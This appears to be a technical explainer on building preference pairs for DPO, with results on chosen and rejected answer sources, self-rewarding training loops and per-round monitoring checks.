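Replacing a model's own answers with another model's makes most sense when the other model can write better ones. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* tested how much the chosen and rejected answers each contribute. The researchers took five answers per prompt from existing datasets and Mistral models, ranked them with a reward model and trained Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT on different combinations. Before DPO, the Llama model's length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 12.7%.

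With UltraFeedback prompts and the best answer always chosen, raising the rejected answer from the worst to the second-best lowered the score only from 36.5 to 33.6. With the worst answer always rejected, improving the chosen answer from second-worst to best raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. But a better chosen answer also widens the reward gap, so further datasets were built to separate the effect of the chosen answer's quality from that of the gap.

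| What changed | Average chosen reward | Average reward gap | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen answers, large gap | −5.15 to −2.98 | 3.45 to 3.54 | 24.3 to 33.0 |
| Better chosen answers, small gap | −6.59 to −3.56 | 1.49 to 1.34 | 21.3 to 28.4 |
| Wider gap, same chosen answers | −2.98 | 1.92 to 3.54 | 31.6 to 33.0 |
| Wider gap, same chosen answers | −3.56 | 1.34 to 4.51 | 28.4 to 29.2 |

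Raising the chosen answer's reward by one point added 2.3 to 4.0 points on AlpacaEval, while widening the gap between the chosen and rejected answers by one point added 0.3 to 0.9. Much of the apparent benefit of contrast therefore comes from the higher quality of the chosen answers. For example, sampling more answers and pairing the best with the worst improves the chosen answer and widens the gap. But the experiments don't show that contrast is unnecessary, because even the small-gap datasets had an average gap above 1.3 on this reward model's scale. According to the same paper, DPO has nothing to learn when the chosen and rejected answers come from identical distributions.

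They also derive what DPO would learn from unlimited pairs in which the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws. If π_w is the distribution of chosen answers and π_l that of rejected ones, the best model under the DPO loss is

π_DPO(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [π_w(y)/π_l(y)]^(1/β).

From this they conclude that the chosen answers limit how good the model can become. In their example, β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, so the solution is exactly the distribution of chosen answers. At the more usual β of 0.1, however, the power is 10. If complete instructions have twice the odds among chosen answers that they have among rejected ones, and nothing else differs, the ideal solution multiplies the reference model's odds of complete instructions by about 1,000. It can therefore give complete instructions far more often than the chosen answers do, although it can't favour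 an answer that never occurs among them.

A natural setup is to have a stronger model write the chosen answer and to sample the rejected one from the current model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* shows that this comes close to supervised fine-tuning if beta is small and the rejected answers are resampled from the current model throughout training. The gradient of a model's log-probability averages to zero over its own samples, so the rejected answers contribute almost nothing to the average update. The update comes mainly from the chosen answers, with a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model.

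The experimental results agree with the theory. On UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval, while supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen answers scored 35.8. On Open Assistant 2, another set of prompts, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7. Generating rejected answers throughout training took extra compute but improved the scores only slightly.

Using only a few of the model's own answers helped more. The researchers mixed rejected answers from the model into static data, and the score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 at a 10% share and to 39.2 at 20%. With poorer chosen answers, a 10% share raised the score only from 25.8 to 27.7. The researchers didn't test larger shares, so these results don't identify the best mixture.

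### A smaller model as the source of rejected answers

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) keeps the chosen answers from a strong teacher, GPT-4o, fixed and varies only the source of the rejected answers. The students are Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each first learned to imitate GPT-4o's solutions to 75,752 coding problems, then trained with DPO on another 24,248 problems. In each DPO pair, the chosen answer was a correct GPT-4o solution and the rejected answer was a program that failed at least one test.

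The experiment tests whether a student's nearly correct answers make good rejected answers when paired with a teacher's solution. It contains no same-policy pairs, because the chosen answer is never the student's. It therefore doesn't show whether A–C, with both answers from one model, would provide more or less training signal than a pair with one or both answers from another model.

The student's own rejected answers came from either the fine-tuned student, where DPO starts, or the original model of the same size. The alternatives came from smaller Qwen2.5 models. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed, averaged over four samples for each of 5,000 held-out problems.

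| Training after the first imitation stage | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 60.2 | 62.9 | 65.2 |
| More imitation, no rejected answers | 56.3 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| DPO, rejects from the fine-tuned student | 52.7 | 58.2 | 63.1 | 65.1 |
| DPO, rejects from the original model | 54.6 | 59.6 | 63.9 | 65.9 |
| DPO, rejects from smaller models (range) | 57.4–58.5 | 61.6–62.6 | 64.7–65.5 | 66.7–67.5 |

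In all 18 combinations of a student and a smaller source model, rejected answers from the smaller model worked better than both kinds of rejected answers from the student itself. For students from 7B to 32B, using their own rejected answers did worse than leaving out rejected answers. At 7B and 14B, it left the student worse than it was before DPO. Rejected answers from three small Llama models also beat the students' own in all nine coding tests, so the advantage doesn't depend on the model family.

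The size of the advantage depends on how the student generates its answers. When it always picked the most likely token instead of sampling, 13 of the 18 smaller sources beat both kinds of own rejects, three tied with the better kind and two did slightly worse. Without sampling, the 14B student trained on the fine-tuned student's rejects solved 63.3% of the problems, compared with 62.5% after further imitation. Own rejects seem to have made sampled programs less reliable without making the student's most likely program worse. Lowering the probability of the student's typical solutions may have spread that probability over worse alternatives.

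Results on other benchmarks were also less uniform. On a weighted average of four other coding benchmarks, 16 of the 18 smaller sources beat both kinds of the student's own rejects. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, 11 of 14 smaller Qwen sources did so, but only one of four did for the 72B student. The mathematics experiments used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher.

Smaller models also need less compute to sample. Generating eight candidates for every coding problem took 2.37 hours of GPU time with the 14B model and 0.53 hours with the 1.5B model. The 0.5B model was slower than the 1.5B model, at 1.22 hours, and its rejected answers were much longer than those of the other Qwen models.

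In a further test, the researchers mixed rejects from the original 14B model with rejects from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and assigned the source at random for each prompt. The 14B student's accuracy rose with the smaller model's share:

| Share of rejects from the 1B model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.73 | 61.58 | 62.04 | 62.67 | 63.28 |

Just over half the gain came from replacing the first quarter. A second mixture, with rejects from Qwen2.5-3B, rose from 59.58 to 62.63.

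### What the smaller model's mistakes contribute

To test whether the student was learning from the specific bug in each rejected program, the researchers gave each problem a rejected program from a different one. They renamed the program's main function to match the new problem and kept the program only if it failed that problem's tests. In another version, they also shuffled the program's tokens, which destroyed its syntax and logic but kept its vocabulary. They used gibberish of the same length as a control.

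| Rejected answers | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, more imitation | 56.30 | 60.89 | 64.50 | 65.00 |
| Gibberish | 57.37 | 60.92 | 64.52 | 65.24 |
| Shuffled code tokens | 57.90 | 61.65 | 65.20 | 65.69 |
| Programs from other problems | 58.65 | 61.97 | 65.25 | 66.36 |
| Programs from the same problem | 58.53 | 62.63 | 65.53 | 67.53 |

The match between problem and program accounts for none of the 7B student's gain over imitation and 27% to 46% of the larger students' gains. Shuffled tokens beat gibberish at every size, by 0.45 to 0.73 points. One difference this small could be noise, but all four are in the same direction. So the student partly learns to write less like the small model, whatever the problem.

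The researchers attribute the rest of the small models' advantage to probability under the reference model, which is higher for the student's own near misses. Across sources, a higher average log-probability per token was associated with lower accuracy, with correlations from −0.75 to −0.97 for the four students. But each correlation is based on only five to eight sources and mostly reflects the difference between the students' own rejected answers and those from other sources.

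Less likely rejects also trained the 14B student better when the researchers kept the source fixed. The advantage ranged from 0.45 to 1.26 points across five sources, even though the selected programs passed the same share of tests and were nearly the same length.

But the same experiment shows that probability explains only part of the difference between sources. The least likely rejects from the original 14B model and randomly selected rejects from the 3B model had the same average log-probability, −0.363 per token. Yet the student reached 62.9% accuracy when trained with these 3B rejects, against 59.9% with the 14B ones.

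The DPO margin doesn't explain the ranking either. With rejects from the fine-tuned 14B student, the log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 6.8 on average and that of the rejected answers by 16.3, giving a margin of only about 1.0 at a beta of 0.1. With rejects from the 3B model, the falls were 10.2 and 63.5, giving a margin of 5.3. The margin's slow growth with the student's own rejects fits the earlier calculation for short score differences. But rejects from the original 14B model produced a margin of 3.6 and still trained the student less well than imitation alone. Likelihood displacement occurred with every source, including those that worked best.

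These results seem to conflict with *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, where the model's own rejected answers were almost harmless. That experiment generated new rejected answers as the model changed and didn't restrict them to failures. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* uses a fixed set of failed programs. Training can keep lowering the probability of those programs after the student has stopped writing them, which may also make the student less likely to write the correct code they contain. Neither study directly tested whether this explains the apparent conflict.

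### Pairs in which both answers come from weaker models

A chosen answer doesn't have to be better than what the model already writes. Suppose the model usually produces answers like A, which scores 1.2, and a weaker model supplies a chosen answer that recommends rinsing the stain in cold water (−0.2) and a rejected one that recommends boiling water (−1.0). Imitating the chosen answer would make the model worse, but the score difference can still push it towards cold water and away from boiling water, without requiring it to copy the rest of either answer.

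This idea is called delta learning. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* cites two papers that found pairs from weaker models can improve a stronger learner: *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) and *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The formula for π_DPO allows this because it depends on the ratio between chosen and rejected answers, not on the chosen answers alone.

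Weak chosen answers can harm the model if the two answers differ in irrelevant ways or if training also imitates the chosen ones. Adding supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, a common remedy for likelihood displacement, would pull the stronger model towards the weaker one's answers. Pairs that improve the model on one task can also weaken its other abilities. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, training on the two worst answers to Open Assistant prompts raised the AlpacaEval score from 12.7 to 15.2 but lowered accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 74.3 to 66.5. When the best answer was chosen instead, IFEval accuracy fell only to 72.3.

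### When the model learns to recognise the source

If one model always writes the chosen answer and another always writes the rejected one, anything that reveals which model wrote an answer also reveals its label. Suppose 80% of the stronger model's answers contain headings, compared with 20% of the weaker model's. A learner that looks only for headings would identify the chosen answer in 64% of pairs, get it wrong in 4%, and have to guess in the remaining 32%. Overall, it would be right about 80% of the time.

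DPO can amplify both this stylistic cue and the openings that contrasting prompts produce. In ordinary same-policy pairs, the cue averages out unless the judge favours a style.

LLaMA-2 picked up Gemma's emojis in Huang and Goyal's pilot, which is a mild problem compared with what could go wrong in safety training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied safety training in *More Is Less*. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* cites that paper as evidence that pairs from several models can lead to superficial shortcuts. For instance, a model could learn to adopt the tone of another model's refusals without learning which requests to refuse.

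The shuffled programs show that a source cue can also help. They contain no working code, so the student can learn only from their vocabulary and other surface features. Moving away from the small model's habits happened to improve the student's programs, but learning to use more headings may not improve a chat model's answers.

One precaution is to have a judge assign the labels, so that each source can supply both chosen and rejected answers. If the stronger model wins 90% of the comparisons, its style will still predict the label, so the developer may also need to balance the wins. Another precaution is to draw both answers from the same outside model. The developer can check the result with a simple classifier that sees only features such as length, headings and opening words. It shouldn't pick the chosen answer much more often than chance, unless those features are part of what the developer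 wants to teach.

### Choosing a source

The test from *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* is a reasonable starting point because it needs only a judge and a few answers per prompt. If the judge usually prefers the model's own answers to the outside model's, there is little reason to replace both answers in a pair. If it usually prefers the outside model's answers, their quality is the main reason to use them, and the next decision is what to pair them with.

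| Source of the answers | Contrast gained | New risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the trained model | Only what sampling and selection provide | None from another source, but good answers may be missing | *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*: first-round gain of 9.45 against 3.14 for Llama-3, but 5.58 against 12.65 for Zephyr |
| Both from a varied set of other models | More varied content and some better answers | The model's own habits go uncorrected; style may predict the label | The same study: static pairs helped Zephyr most at first, then its own pairs did |
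| Chosen from a stronger model, rejected from the trained one | Better chosen answers | Little gain over imitation; fixed near misses can do harm | *What Matters in Data for DPO?*: 37.6 against 35.8 for imitation; *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*: worse than imitation from 7B to 32B |
| Chosen from a stronger model, rejected from a smaller one | Better chosen answers and less familiar mistakes | The source reveals the label; evidence covers only code and mathematics | *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*: all 18 smaller sources beat own rejects on sampled code |
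| Both from weaker models | A direction of improvement without a strong teacher | Imitating the chosen answer can lower quality | *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* and *Decomposing the Delta*: gains for stronger learners |

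## Training for several rounds on the model's own pairs

Training in rounds gives a developer another source of answers, because each round leaves behind an older copy of the model. But as the model improves, its answers may become harder to tell apart.

### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model both to write answers and to judge them. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer, then repeated these steps:

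1. A fixed helper model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer three times on a five-point scale, and the average becomes its score.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, unless their scores tie.
5. DPO trains the current model on the pairs, and the result starts the next round.

The win rate on AlpacaEval was 9.94% after fine-tuning, 15.38% after one round of DPO, and 20.44% after two. The model also became a slightly better judge, with the share of human-ranked pairs it ordered correctly rising from 78.7% to 81.7%. However, its average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, and these win rates are not corrected for length, so some of the gain may come from longer answers. Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off eventually, but stopped too early to see it.

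*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran the loop for four rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a baseline, with a control on answer length. The win rates by round were 26.93%, 30.38%, 34.87% and 35.49%, so the last round added only 0.6 percentage points.

### Why the contrast can shrink

The reward gap between the best and worst samples shrinks only if the worst improve more than the best, which is likely when training removes a recurring mistake. Suppose a third of a model's answers to the stain question recommend bleach. Seven samples then include at least one such answer 94% of the time. If training cuts the share to 5%, this falls to 30%. That improvement weakens the signal, because most of the remaining pairs look like A–B.

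The grading scale can have the same effect. Once the best answer scores five out of five, any improvement in the worst one narrows the gap. Ties also become more common, and because the loop discards them, each round may yield fewer pairs.

DPO can also reduce the variety of answers, which leaves fewer real alternatives to compare. Meanwhile, the judge has to make finer distinctions. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the judge's accuracy rose by three percentage points while the win rate doubled. They measured that accuracy on a fixed set of human-written answers, so it doesn't measure how well the judge could tell the model's later answers apart.

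### What a new reference model changes

At the start of each round, the usual loop replaces the reference model with a copy of the model about to be trained, so every DPO margin returns to zero. A pair like A–C that reached a margin of 2 in the previous round had a weight of 0.12 by then, but it starts the new round at 0.5 again. Resetting the reference therefore makes the model learn more from familiar contrasts.

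The disadvantage is that the penalty for drifting now applies only to the latest round. With the same rewards in every round, the exact solution after T rounds is

π_T(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp(T · r(y)/β),

where π_0 is the initial model. Four rounds at a beta of 0.1 have the same solution as one round at 0.025. For pair A–B, one round multiplies the odds of A over B by about 7, and four rounds multiply them by about 3,000. Real training stops short of this, but repeated resets can turn a slight preference into near certainty and so reduce variety.

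Keeping the initial model as the reference would limit the total drift. Familiar contrasts would then start with large margins and small weights, so later rounds would concentrate on what the model hasn't yet learned.

### A ninefold fall in the score gap

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the contrast between chosen and rejected answers over four rounds of self-rewarding training of Llama-3.1-8B. An outside judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers from each round. The gap between the chosen and rejected scores shrank by a factor of nine, while the cosine similarity of the answers' last-layer hidden states rose.

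GPT-4o-mini scored the answers in every round, so the shrinking gap can't come from a change in the scoring standard. But the model being trained selected the pairs. If it became worse at judging its own answers, it would more often pair answers that GPT-4o-mini scored equally, and the gap would shrink even if the samples were as varied as before. Scoring random pairs from each round would help show whether the gap shrank because of worse selection or less varied samples.

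Wang and colleagues argue that the growing similarity makes the DPO gradient vanish and training collapse. Their theorem limits the length of the score difference d:

|d| ≤ C · |h_c − h_r|,

where h_c and h_r are the hidden vectors of the chosen and rejected answers. The proof follows a straight line from one vector to the other, and C is the fastest rate at which the score vector changes along that line.

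C is finite for every pair, but it depends on the pair and on the model. If the distance between the vectors falls from 1 to 0.1 while C rises from 2 to 20, the bound stays at 2. In a single frozen model whose hidden vectors stay within a bounded region, C would have an upper limit shared by all pairs, so d would have to shrink with the distance. But each round changes the model, and the theorem doesn't limit how C changes with it. So the bound alone doesn't prove that the gradient vanishes over the rounds.

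The proof has other gaps. It uses the derivative of the hidden vector with respect to the text, which doesn't exist because text consists of separate tokens. It also assumes that training doesn't change the map from text to hidden vectors. Finally, the bound uses distance, but the measurements use cosine similarity, which ignores the vectors' lengths.

Every round starts with a DPO margin near zero, including the first, which brought the largest gain. The margin therefore doesn't by itself show that the landscape is flat, though the appendix also presents it as a sign of that. The plain loop didn't collapse either. Its raw AlpacaEval win rate rose from 5.96% before DPO to 10.99%, 15.71%, 17.08% and 19.69% after successive rounds.

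This could be tested directly by computing |d| for a few hundred pairs in each round. However, Adam would offset much of the effect of any decrease common to all the pairs.

### Old rejected answers and newer chosen ones

The remedy proposed by Wang and colleagues takes the two answers from different points in training. Each round works as follows:

1. The current model and the initial fine-tuned model each write seven answers to every prompt. The current model scores all 14.
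2. The current model's highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring of the 14 becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO trains a temporary "future" model on these pairs, starting from the current model.
4. The future model writes seven more answers, and the current model scores them. If the best of these beats the chosen answer, it replaces it. The rejected answer stays the same.
5. DPO trains the current model on the updated pairs. The future model has then served its purpose.

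For the stain question, the initial model can still produce the bleach answer after the current model has stopped producing it. But in the first round the two models are the same, so the rejected answer is the worst of 14 samples from one model.

With temporal self-rewarding, Llama-3.1-8B reached a win rate of 29.44% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after two rounds, compared with 19.69% after four rounds of the plain loop. With length correction, the scores were 27.94% and 19.92%. The length-corrected lead was 12.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 5.1 for Mistral-7B and 3.1 for Llama-3.1-70B, but almost zero for Llama-3.2-3B. The ICML 2026 version of *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* also reports benefits in online reinforcement learning on mathematics.

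### Contrast, better chosen answers or more rounds

Each round of the full method includes two DPO runs, so two rounds take as many runs as four rounds of the plain loop. But if the plain loop also draws seven answers per prompt in each round, it needs 28 per prompt over four rounds, while the full method needs 42 over two. An ablation helps separate the effects of the method's parts. The table gives raw AlpacaEval win rates.

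| Version | DPO runs per round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 1 | 10.99 | 15.71 | 17.08 | 19.69 |
| Old rejected answers only | 1 | 11.61 | 19.69 | 27.20 | 29.06 |
| Old rejected answers and future chosen ones | 2 | 19.07 | 29.44 | – | – |

After four DPO runs, old rejected answers alone do almost as well as the full method. They account for 96% of its raw lead over the plain loop and 72% of its length-corrected lead. Better chosen answers raise the second-round score from 19.69 to 29.44, but producing them takes an extra DPO run. Using that run for another round with old rejected answers works about as well.

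Using old rejected answers gives a lead of only 0.6 points in the first round, when the old and current models are the same. The lead grows to 4.0 points in the second round and about 10 in the third, so the benefit seems to come from the difference between the models, not just from having more samples to choose from.

This still doesn't show that a larger reward gap is what helps. An old answer also tends to be less likely under the current model, and its style can reveal which version wrote it. If the chosen answers were random samples from the current model π_t and the rejected ones were random samples from π_0, the ideal DPO solution would be

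π(y) ∝ π_t(y) · [π_t(y)/π_0(y)]^(1/β).

This formula includes no judge, so training would continue whatever change had already taken place, including a drift towards longer answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that their method stops working if ordinary self-rewarding brings no improvement. One useful control would pair random current answers with random old ones, and another would match the reward gaps of old and current pairs.

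Taking the chosen and rejected answers from different sources isn't enough by itself. The same experiments included two versions of SPIN, which uses answers from a dataset as the chosen ones and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. Neither version exceeded a raw win rate of 7.20%.

The choice of judge also affects win rates. Replacing the model's own judgements with those of AutoJ-13B, a separate judge model, raised the plain loop's final raw win rate from 19.69% to 28.94%, but the length-corrected rate barely changed, from 19.92% to 19.59%. With the full method and the same outside judge, the raw rate rose from 31.30% to 35.40% in the second round, while the corrected rate fell from 26.61% to 19.87%. This would happen if the answers grew longer without getting better.

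### A theory that counts confidence as success

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more optimistic account of repeated rounds. In its theory, the self-reward is the log-probability the current model assigns to an answer, so no judge grades the text. The model samples pairs of answers, and a squared-error version of the DPO loss fits the model's implicit rewards to the differences in log-probability.

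With beta defined as in DPO, the exact solution for one round is

π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 + 1/β).

This is the same as lowering the temperature, applied to whole answers. At a beta of 0.1, the power is 11. In the stain example, A, B and C have log-probabilities of −120, −112 and −115. If these were the only possible answers, the model would soon write almost nothing but B, which leaves out the cold rinse. C, the bleach answer, would also gain on A, the best of the three.

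Fu and colleagues first prove that a single round can fail in hard cases. Failure here means that the model gives its own most likely answer a probability of 1/2 or less. The risk grows with κ₀, the average of 1 divided by the initial model's probability for its most likely answer. Their main theorem covers T rounds with n pairs each. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the model's favourite answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

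[1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)] / (γδ√n).

Here c is the lowest probability that the model assigns to its most likely answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so low initial confidence matters less with each round.

The theorem assumes that c and γ stay above zero in every round. This excludes a model that spreads its probability ever more thinly or gives its top two answers equal probability. It allows a model that writes the same answer every time, which is in fact the goal of the training. If the most likely answer has a probability of 0.9, two samples are identical at least 81% of the time and provide no contrast. The theorem also doesn't require the most likely answer to be good by any outside standard.

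The guarantee is of little use for long answers. If some prompt's most likely answer has a log-probability of −112, c is at most about 10^−49. Ignoring γ and δ, each round would then need around 10^49 pairs for the bound to drop below 1. The theory is more relevant to short answers on tasks where the answers the model is more confident in are more likely to be correct. Fu and colleagues cite work in which log-probability rewards did better than trained reward models on reasoning tasks.

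### What happens in longer loops

Experiments suggest that the judge often limits how long a model keeps improving over repeated rounds of training. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small model learned from feedback over 14 simulated days on WebShop, an online shopping benchmark. When it judged its own work, its average score reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27.0 by day 14. The final score was 63.2 with the true reward and 14.2 without any learning. All four self-judging runs that finished scored lower on day 14 than on day 7. The self-judging and true-reward runs differed only in the judge, so repeated training doesn't by itself explain the decline.

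*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop that kept improving for ten rounds. One model writes difficult tasks, a second answers them, and a reward model, which is also trained in every round, judges the answers. With a frozen judge, progress matched the full method for about three rounds and then levelled off, ending 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. G-Zero, a method that uses DPO without a judge, peaked in the second round.

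To avoid training the judge on its own verdicts, Chu and colleagues labelled its pairs by how the answers were produced. In one kind of pair, they labelled the answering model's answer as better than the task-writing model's. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with 87.9% of these labels at first but only about 66% later, as the tasks grew harder and the answers closer in quality. In the other kind, they labelled an answer assembled from smaller subtasks as better than one written in a single attempt. Claude agreed with only 21.1% of these labels in the first round but 70–80% in later ones. A labelling rule can therefore become more or less reliable as the models change. This loop used reinforcement learning and started from an existing reward model, so it doesn't show that DPO with self-judging can last ten rounds.

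Output variety and accuracy don't always fall together. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) extended its training to four rounds with IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss. In one setup, the number of distinct outputs per 100 fell from 82 in the second round to 5 in the fourth, while accuracy rose slightly, from 35.4% to 36.5%. In another, accuracy dropped from 35.1% to 6.7% in the third round, although 99 of 100 outputs were still distinct.

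### What to check after each round

Before the first round, set aside about 500 prompts and choose an outside judge that will play no part in training. Keep the prompts, the judge and the sampling settings the same throughout, and save the model after every round. Then record five things:

1. Measure the average reward gap under the outside judge, both for the selected pairs and for random pairs. Also record how often this judge agrees with the training labels.
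2. Measure the similarity of random pairs with a fixed embedding model. The hidden states of the model being trained change their meaning from round to round.
3. Record the tie rate, which is the share of prompts on which the training judge gives the best and worst answers the same score. Count these before discarding them.
4. Compare the log-probability of the chosen answers at the start and end of the round, to detect likelihood displacement.
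5. Measure the win rate on the held-out prompts against the initial model, with a correction for length.

For a win rate near 50% measured on 500 prompts, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so a three-point change in one round may be due to chance.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gap falls, similarity rises, win rate still rises | The model has dropped common mistakes | Continue, but watch the tie rate |
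| Reward gap is small, ties are frequent, win rate is flat | Too little contrast is left | Try harder prompts, more samples or old rejected answers |
| Outside judge agrees with fewer labels | The training judge is failing, or the pairs have become too close | Relabel a sample of clear pairs; if agreement is still low, replace the judge |
| Chosen log-probability falls, win rate rises | Probability may be moving to better answers | Read new samples before changing anything |
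| Chosen log-probability and win rate both fall | Displacement may be doing harm | Return to the last good model, then filter the pairs or lower the learning rate |
| Raw win rate rises, corrected rate falls | The judge may be rewarding length | Balance the lengths within pairs or change the judge |
| Similarity rises sharply, win rate holds | The model may be repeating a few safe answers | Stop if users need variety, or return to an earlier model |

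It is best to check the labels before adding contrast. If the judge has started to rank worse answers higher, using rejected answers from earlier rounds will widen the gap between the chosen and rejected answers and push the model further in the wrong direction.
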